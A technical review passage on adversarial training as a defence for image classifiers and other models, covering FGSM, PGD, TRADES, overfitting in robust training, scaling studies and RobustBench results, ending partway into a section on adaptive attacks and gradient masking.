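# Adversarial training as a defence for image classifiers, part-of-speech taggers, segmentation models and graph node classifiers

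## What adversarial training is and what it is meant to achieve

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs altered, within a fixed limit, to make that model fail. An altered input is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. During training, a program creates these examples using the model's current parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gives each one the original input's correct label, and adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on it. The program then repeats the process with the updated model.

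Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network misclassify it, and found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture in one set of photographs an ostrich. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including networks trained on entirely different images.

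Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to dating the field from that discovery. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, had already fooled spam filters with a few well-chosen changes that left an email readable. The attention to deep networks and the search for a defence came later. Many proposed defences have since failed. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe adversarial training as the "de facto" approach to the problem.

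Two other techniques have "adversarial" in their names but little in common with adversarial training. A generative adversarial network consists of two networks trained against each other so that one learns to produce realistic data. Domain-adversarial training encourages a model to learn features that do not reveal which dataset an input came from.

### What the attacker may do

Assessing a model's robustness requires a threat model, which specifies what the model has to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model through assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

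An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). With a malware detector, the only error worth causing is to have a malicious program classified as harmless, since nobody gains from getting a harmless one flagged. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a secret algorithm seldom stays secret. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

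The attacker's capability is defined mathematically by a perturbation set, which contains every altered version of an input that the threat model permits. For images, the usual choice is a limit ε (epsilon) on how far each pixel value may move up or down, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the whole image. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8. This limit is a crude stand-in for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly also fail against a more realistic attacker.

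NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training, for instance by tampering with the training data. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) uses "poisoning" only for attacks that plant a hidden trigger in the model. Standard adversarial training is a defence against evasion, even though it involves the defender altering the training data.

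Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right after a named attack has altered them, and it is only an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack may lower it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how wrong this figure can be. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can identify, but the attack in that evaluation was too weak to find this.

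### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put the whole method into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and 𝒮 the set of permitted changes. The loss L is large when the model gives the correct label little probability, and 𝔼 is the average over the data distribution 𝒟.

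The inner maximisation in the formula is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to one input that raises the loss most while the parameters stay fixed. The outer minimisation is the search for parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which no change to the input is permitted.

This objective is attractive because it covers a whole set of attacks, including ones not yet invented. If the loss is small for every change in 𝒮, no attack that stays inside 𝒮 can succeed. Statisticians had studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work around 1940.

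The inner maximisation is hard to solve because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks over the perturbation set, and no practical method is sure to find the highest. Adversarial training therefore uses an attack to find a damaging change, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with certified training, which minimises an upper bound. In practice, adversarial training produces a model that did well against the attack used in training, but the guarantee in the formula does not carry over to it.

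The outer half is also difficult, because the attacker's best change shifts whenever the parameters do. A training step attacks each input in a small batch, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered inputs as if they were ordinary data. It is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that does lower it. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and typical networks meet neither condition. They acknowledge this and rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

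### The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had used an expensive numerical search to make each example, too slow for routine training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with one line of algebra. Close to an input x, a straight-line approximation to the loss is

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

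The gradient g has one entry per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each term can be handled alone: move the value by the full ε, upwards if gᵢ is positive and downwards if it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

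$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of the gradient g. A single pass of backpropagation, which training already uses, computes g.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same algebra to explain why adversarial examples exist. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and picks a class by the sign of the total. If there are n values, the average absolute weight is m and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total increases by εmn.

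A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and the limit is 8/255, about 0.031. Each value then contributes a shift of only about 0.0003, but the shifts all point the same way, and together they come to

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96.$$

An image with a score of +0.5 ends at about −0.46 and changes class, although no pixel has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01, randomly moving each value up or down by 8/255 with equal probability typically shifts the score by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than the attack does. A classifier can therefore appear stable under random noise and still be vulnerable to an attack.

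This happens with real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made 1.6% errors. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.25, FGSM raised that to 99%. For a linear model the method is exact, and the inner maximisation disappears: with labels y of +1 and −1, weights w and the standard logistic loss, Feng and Paudice write the worst case for one example as

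$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big),$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on the worst case thus charges the model for large weights, much as some older penalties do, except that here the charge fades once the model classifies an example with room to spare.

It is unclear whether the argument extends to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, and attributed the networks' vulnerability to their being too linear, where the earlier suspicion was that they were too irregular. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that the network is linear around an input. It found that an input and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions, and that the network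 was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one, which is the opposite of what the assumption predicts. The explanation is simple arithmetic and undisputed for linear models, but it looks incomplete at best for deep networks, even though FGSM succeeds as an attack on them.

### Projected gradient descent

If the loss bends, one long step along a straight-line approximation can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

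$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns a point that has left the perturbation set to the nearest permitted one. With a per-pixel limit this is mere clipping. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 brightness levels under a limit of 8. A pixel that moved the same way every time would travel 14 levels, and the projection holds it at 8. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs; it descends on the negative of the loss.)

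PGD usually starts from a random point in the set. A careful evaluation repeats it from several because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The runs ended at many different local maxima with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The result is decent evidence about gradient searches, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out a rare maximum with much higher loss that such searches miss.

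The extra steps take computing time, since each needs its own gradient, but they are hard to avoid. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large limit, the networks overfitted to that narrow kind of example and showed no robustness to PGD. With a small limit, where the loss is often close to linear, FGSM was a reasonable substitute.

### One objective, four tasks

Nothing in the min-max objective mentions images. Applying it elsewhere means deciding again what the model labels and what belongs in the perturbation set.

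| Task | What the model labels | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | The whole image, once | Pixel values, each within a small limit |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Every word in a sentence (noun, verb and so on) | In training, usually the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words; in a real attack, words or characters |
| Semantic segmentation | Every pixel (road, person, sky) | Pixel values, each within a small limit |
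| Node classification | Every node in a graph, such as each paper in a citation network | Links between nodes, which the attacker adds or deletes, and the nodes' own features |

Images are the easy case because, as NIST points out, they offer a continuous domain in which gradient methods apply directly. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a link in a graph can't be partly added, and swapping one word for another may change the correct answer. Part-of-speech tagging, segmentation and node classification also involve many predictions per input, so one change can upset several of them at once.

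### Regularisation and defence

Researchers have used adversarial training for two purposes, regularisation and defence. Regularisation means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, so that it does better on new, ordinary data; the relevant score is clean accuracy. Defence means resisting an attacker, and the relevant score is robust accuracy.

The first experiments aimed at regularisation. Szegedy and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training of a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and reduced its test error to below 1.2%. A network of that size had a test error of 1.6% with only a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They obtained the gain only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers, so their method differed slightly from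 the one later work adopted.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples from MNIST and measured its error on both. Clean error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes in a test set of 10,000 digits, and a larger network reached 0.78% on average. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, an improvement that could not have been predicted from the change in clean error.

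Higher accuracy on a clean test set does not necessarily mean a model is harder to attack, because the test set contains ordinary inputs and an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary data almost never contains. Robust accuracy can also rise while clean accuracy falls. This is common enough that a line of methods, beginning with TRADES, exists to balance the two, as *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) recounts.

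Even the 17.9% is doubtful as a defence result, because it was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, at a perturbation limit of 0.25. Mądry and colleagues later found that FGSM training gave no protection against PGD on the same digits at a limit of 0.3. The networks differed, so this does not prove that the 2014 model would also have failed, but it is a reason not to assume that the model would have resisted PGD.

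The two purposes require different evidence. A claim about regularisation needs a held-out test set and a comparison with regularisers that need less computation, such as dropout. A claim about defence needs a stated threat model and a serious attempt to break the model under that threat model. Carlini and colleagues ask for the same effort from researchers who only want to know a system's worst case and have no human attacker in mind. They calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so random testing is not enough.

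## Adversarial training of image classifiers: methods, gains and costs

Most later work on image classifiers modifies the training loop that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. They tested the loop on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network (a standard design for image classifiers) with layers ten times wider than usual, and limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255 of its range. One pass through the loop goes as follows.

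1. Take a small batch of labelled images and crop and flip them at random, as in ordinary training.
2. Add random noise to each image, keeping every pixel value within 8 levels of the original.
3. With the parameters fixed, take seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, clipping after every step.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and update the parameters to reduce it.
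5. Discard the altered images and attack the next batch using the updated parameters.

Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from restarting PGD several times per image during training, because each image gets a new random start each time it is used.

This network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against the seven-step PGD used in training and 45.8% against a 20-step version. Attackers who could not see the parameters did worse. PGD examples made on an independently trained copy of the network left accuracy at 64.2%, and examples made on a normally trained copy left it at 86.0%, just below the clean figure. The method did much better on MNIST, with 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, at a perturbation limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to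 1.

Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small MNIST network against PGD, it gave every image the same label, although the same network classified accurately after ordinary training. Their explanation is that a simple boundary may separate the training images of two classes, but separating the whole box of altered images around each one requires a more complicated boundary.

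### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

An ordinary training step computes one gradient. Adding k attack steps raises this to k+1, or eight with the settings above. This count slightly overstates the extra compute, because an attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the parameters. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure compute in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the network on an image. An ordinary training step takes about three forward passes, and an attack step about two. A seven-step loop therefore takes about 17, between five and six times as much compute as ordinary training. Their own recipe, with ten attack steps and a more elaborate loss, takes nine times as much.

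Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reported in *Fast is better than free* that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model took about 83 hours to train on one consumer graphics card. An earlier method, "free" adversarial training, had cut this to about 11 hours by using each backward pass both to alter the image and to update the parameters. Wong and colleagues used FGSM, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, changing only the starting point and the step size. They tested the resulting CIFAR-10 models using a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

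| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training examples apparently need to cover the whole perturbation set. One step from the clean image changes almost every pixel value by exactly 8 levels, so the network is never trained on smaller changes. With a random start and a step of 8, about half the values stop short of the 8-level limit, and with a step of 10 about three-eighths do. A step of 16 moves every value to the limit regardless of its starting point, and the network fails again.

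Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes with one-step training, compared with 83 hours for Mądry and colleagues. Most of the speed-up came from a different network, a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer passes over the data, and lower-precision arithmetic, rather than from the change of attack. With the same changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes and 50.69% in a 69-minute run. One-step training is therefore about three times faster at reaching 45%. The paper's claim that it is "as effective" as PGD training holds against Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model, but not against the 69-minute run.

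The robustness that adversarial training gives seems to be real, at least in small networks. Wong and colleagues used formal verification to compute the exact robust accuracy of two small MNIST networks at a perturbation limit of 0.1. This method proves for each image whether any permitted change could fool the network. The network trained with FGSM scored 96.8% and the one trained with PGD 96.7%.

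The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which training proceeds normally for a while and then accuracy against PGD suddenly collapses. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots a CIFAR-10 run in which this happened around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). At the same time, accuracy against FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The jump on test images shows that the network had adapted to FGSM, the only attack used in training, rather than memorised its training images. A defender who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the collapse.

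*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking, in which the gradient stops pointing towards adversarial examples. A single step along the gradient then fails to produce one, so the training loss falls, but an attack with more steps still succeeds. The crudest fix is to measure PGD accuracy on a few training images during training and stop when it drops. Wong and colleagues recovered 38.86% robust accuracy this way for the run that started from the clean image, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% at that point.

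*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several later, better remedies. GradAlign keeps the gradients at the clean and the altered image similar, N-FGSM strengthens the perturbation and drops the projection, and other methods learn the starting point or take it from earlier epochs. According to the paper, none of these methods adequately explains the mechanism. Researchers were still studying the problem in June 2026, when *SORA* (2026), a paper on low-compute second-order attacks for training, included plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether other methods overcome the collapse.

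### TRADES and early stopping

Mądry and colleagues' loop trains only on altered images, and the defender has no direct control over how much clean accuracy it costs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two groups. Some images the model gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across. The robust error is exactly the sum of the two rates. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

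$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ(x) is the list of the model's class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the largest disagreement an attacker can create between the model's predictions for the clean and altered images, and it doesn't use the correct label. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. PGD searches for the worst δ as before, but it must start from a tiny random displacement because at the clean image the predictions are identical, so the gradient is zero and the search can't move.

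Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked each model with 20-step PGD.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, at a limit of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, a difference Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

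With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Mądry and colleagues' model had 47.04% under a comparable attack. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) attributed most of this difference to overfitting in the earlier model rather than to a better algorithm. Rice and colleagues repeated the Mądry experiment and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on the altered training images kept falling.

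They called this robust overfitting. It develops over many epochs and affects both PGD and one-step training. The model fits its training images too closely, whereas in catastrophic overfitting it fits a weak attack. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually keeps improving throughout training, so researchers had little reason to stop early.

TRADES overfits in the same way. When Rice and colleagues reproduced it, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. The published result had come from an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training). Plain PGD training did as well when they stopped it early too. In both cases the best checkpoint was the one that scored highest on the test images, which slightly inflates the result. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation images avoids this.

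The decline appeared on every dataset tested. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 28.1% to 21.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with perturbations limited to 4/255, although the final figure varied considerably between epochs. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor larger networks prevented the decline. Penalising large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images all helped to some degree, but none alone did better than stopping training early. Only training with additional unlabelled images produced better models, and only at certain epochs, because the results varied widely.

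### More data and larger networks

TRADES can easily use unlabelled images, since its second term needs no labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) presents a version called robust self-training. A normally trained model first labels the additional images. The robust model then trains on these and the original data, learning to give the same answers on clean and altered versions of each image.

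Image generators later removed the need to collect the additional images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. The best checkpoint came at about epoch 87 out of 400 without generated images, but at the end of training with 20 million of them, when short runs left the model undertrained. Robust overfitting thus seems to result largely from a shortage of data, because CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for learning ordinary classification but too few for learning classification under attack.

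RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lets readers compare these methods on equal terms by testing models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks. The designers chose AutoAttack, as *RobustBench* explains, because it had lowered almost all the robustness figures in a large re-examination of published defences. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255, as they stood in April 2026 (the TRADES model trained at a slightly smaller limit).

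| Model | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES), 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
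| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks in the table differ in size, so the table doesn't separate the effect of data from the effect of size. Leaderboard entries for a single network, WideResNet-70-16 (267 million parameters), separate them better. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained it to 57.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone and to 65.87% with extra data. The same network reached 66.10% in 2021 with 100 million synthetic images, and 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million from a better generator.

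The much smaller PreActResNet-18 reached 58.50% with the 100 million synthetic images of 2021, more than the large network reached without additional data. The large network scored 7.6 points higher than the small one on those same images, so size still helps once there is enough data. The rise from the low 50s to the 70s on CIFAR-10 came more from data than from any change in the loss function.

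Results are far lower on harder datasets. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench in April 2026, which again used 50 million synthetic images, had 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. The lowest entry, an early-stopped PreActResNet-18 from Rice and colleagues, had 18.95% robust accuracy and 53.83% clean accuracy.

For ImageNet, researchers usually allow the attacker smaller perturbations. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. With perturbations limited to 2/255, it had 43.43% robust accuracy and 60.90% clean accuracy. At 4/255, these fell to 30.18% and 55.45%. Free adversarial training took 52 hours and reached nearly the same robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was three to five points higher. These 2020 results are for a mid-sized network. They were measured with PGD, so they can't be compared directly with the AutoAttack scores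 above.

Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. The largest one on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 57.58% robust accuracy, well below the best convolutional networks, but it was trained without synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the same design reached 35.08%, slightly more than a WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million synthetic images.

As of April 2026, neither leaderboard had an entry from 2025 or 2026. Bartoldson and colleagues still hold the CIFAR-10 record, because the one entry with a higher AutoAttack score fell below theirs under a further attack. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have turned to other problems and stopped submitting.

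### Scaling laws and the human limit

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and computing could go. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, and in these runs the networks saw each image essentially once. They then fitted a formula that researchers had developed for language models:

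$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and L the TRADES loss on the test set. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E vary with the quality of the generated images, and the formula then predicted the results for two generator settings left out of the fit.

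The practical lesson was that, with good synthetic images, the network and dataset should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the 267-million-parameter record model of 2023 was too large for its computing budget. A 79-million-parameter network with the same budget reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost one percentage point more than the record model. The 73.71% model was then trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images, with one real CIFAR-10 image mixed in for every seven synthetic ones. Training took more than 10²¹ floating-point arithmetic operations.

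The formula predicts robust accuracy of no more than about 90%, even with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computing. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance at about 90%, and reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates nearly a billionfold beyond their largest run, so small errors in the fitted exponents would change it enormously. It also assumes WideResNets and the present training recipe. The forecast is best read as an argument that scaling alone is hopeless, which is how Bartoldson and colleagues use it when they call for more efficient algorithms and architectures.

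The human figure comes from a small study. The research team's best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it also got wrong without the attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, classified the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then classified the clean versions. The people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images, and at least 21% lower for each person. Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, which would give it 85.31% overall on the same assumption. There is no score for GPT-4 on the clean versions, so we can't tell how much of its difficulty came from the attack.

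Bartoldson and colleagues then counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, and the pictures do seem to show the wrong class because the attack had, for example, drawn a different animal into a blurry picture of a horse. The others showed nothing recognisable. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%.

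If this is right, some of what the benchmark counts as failure is correct behaviour. The limit of 8/255 was supposed to keep the right answer the same, but it does not always do so on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Training may also suffer, because adversarial training gives every altered image its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that training attacks also produce invalid images, in which case the model is learning from some wrong labels.

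The close match between the human estimate and the forecast limit is weaker evidence than it looks. Three researchers who knew the study's purpose are a small and unusual sample. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean images in the set, so the attack can't account for all their errors. And the images were made to fool this one network, so people might do better or worse on images made to fool another. Bartoldson and colleagues recognise this, citing Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

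### Whether accuracy and robustness must trade off

Several researchers have argued that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues credit Tsipras and colleagues with the first theoretical demonstration, and add a simple example of their own. In it, every input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between negative and positive at every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on clean data, but it is always wrong under attack, because an attacker who can move an input by ε can push it into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so it is much less accurate on clean data but much more robust.

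The mathematics is correct, but the example covers only perturbations that change the correct label. An input moved to the next interval has the other label there, so a classifier is right to change its answer. The example shows that a perturbation set containing such changes forces a trade-off, but it does not establish whether a label-preserving set would. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lies somewhere between these cases if Bartoldson and colleagues are right that about 7% of the test images become invalid.

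The experiments with TRADES are better evidence. The network, the data and the attack stayed the same, and every increase in the weight on robustness raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. Two leaderboard entries from 2021 and 2022, both using a WideResNet-70-16 and a million synthetic images, show a similar trade-off. One has 88.54% clean and 64.20% robust accuracy, and the other has 89.01% and 63.35%. The second entry's title says that robustness and accuracy "could be reconcilable" under a proper definition.

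Clean and robust accuracy have, however, risen together over the years. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reached 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, about five and six points more than TRADES, with a smaller network. The gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained models and the leaderboard's normally trained model shrank from 7.6 points for the 2017 model to 1.1 for the 2024 model. However, that normally trained model is an ordinary one. The best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%, as Bartoldson and colleagues note, so the 2024 model's real gap is nearer six points.

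Combining networks can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100, it raises clean accuracy to 83.08%, from 75.22% for the best single network, while robust accuracy falls from 42.66% to 41.80%. The method requires running both networks on every image.

A defender with a given network and dataset should therefore expect to lose some clean accuracy. The amount depends heavily on the data and the method, and the losses that researchers measured in 2019 were not inevitable. Researchers don't yet know whether enough data would eliminate the loss entirely, and this will be hard to determine with a benchmark in which some of the attacked images have the wrong label.

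### Attacks outside the trained perturbation set

All the robust accuracies so far are for attacks within, or very near, the limit used in training. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their finished models at other limits. Accuracy was equal or better below the training limit, as expected, since a smaller limit gives the attacker fewer changes to choose from. The MNIST model's accuracy dropped sharply just above the training limit.

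Attacks can also be limited by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which restricts the total change rather than each value separately. Rice and colleagues used an ℓ2 limit of 128/255 for CIFAR-10. This lets an attacker move one colour value by 128 levels, 16 times the per-pixel limit. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels stays within the per-pixel limit but gives an ℓ2 distance of about 443 levels, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a guarantee for one would not cover the other. The scores aren't comparable either. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, PGD training reached 71.6% robust accuracy at the ℓ2 limit and 56.8% at the per-pixel limit, but each model faced the kind of attack it had trained on.

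Some protection does seem to carry over. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST model, trained only with the per-pixel limit, remained quite accurate under PGD at an ℓ2 distance of 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse a person. This result shows only that the model resisted one gradient-based attack at that distance.

Small geometric changes fall outside both sets. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes pixel values by 255 levels along a sharp edge between black and white. Zhang and colleagues leave out rotations, translations and deformations, although they think their framework could extend to them. Other researchers have trained on such transformations, or on several kinds of perturbation at once. The defender then has to specify each kind of change in advance and find an attack that can search for its worst case during training.

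## How adaptive attacks test a defence

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and it can be far too high if the attack suits the model badly. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so an attack with default settings may work poorly on a new defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, since a single successful one is enough to break the defence.

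An adaptive attacker studies the finished defence to work out why standard attacks fail, then designs an attack that avoids the problem while staying within the perturbation set the defender specified. Standard attacks often fail because of gradient masking, which makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not eliminate them.

### The forms of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues distinguish shattered, stochastic and vanishing or exploding gradients.

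Shattered gradients come from operations that have no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the row the same, so the derivative is zero, while raising the value past 0.7 flips a digit. With a gradient of zero, PGD has no direction in which to change the pixel.

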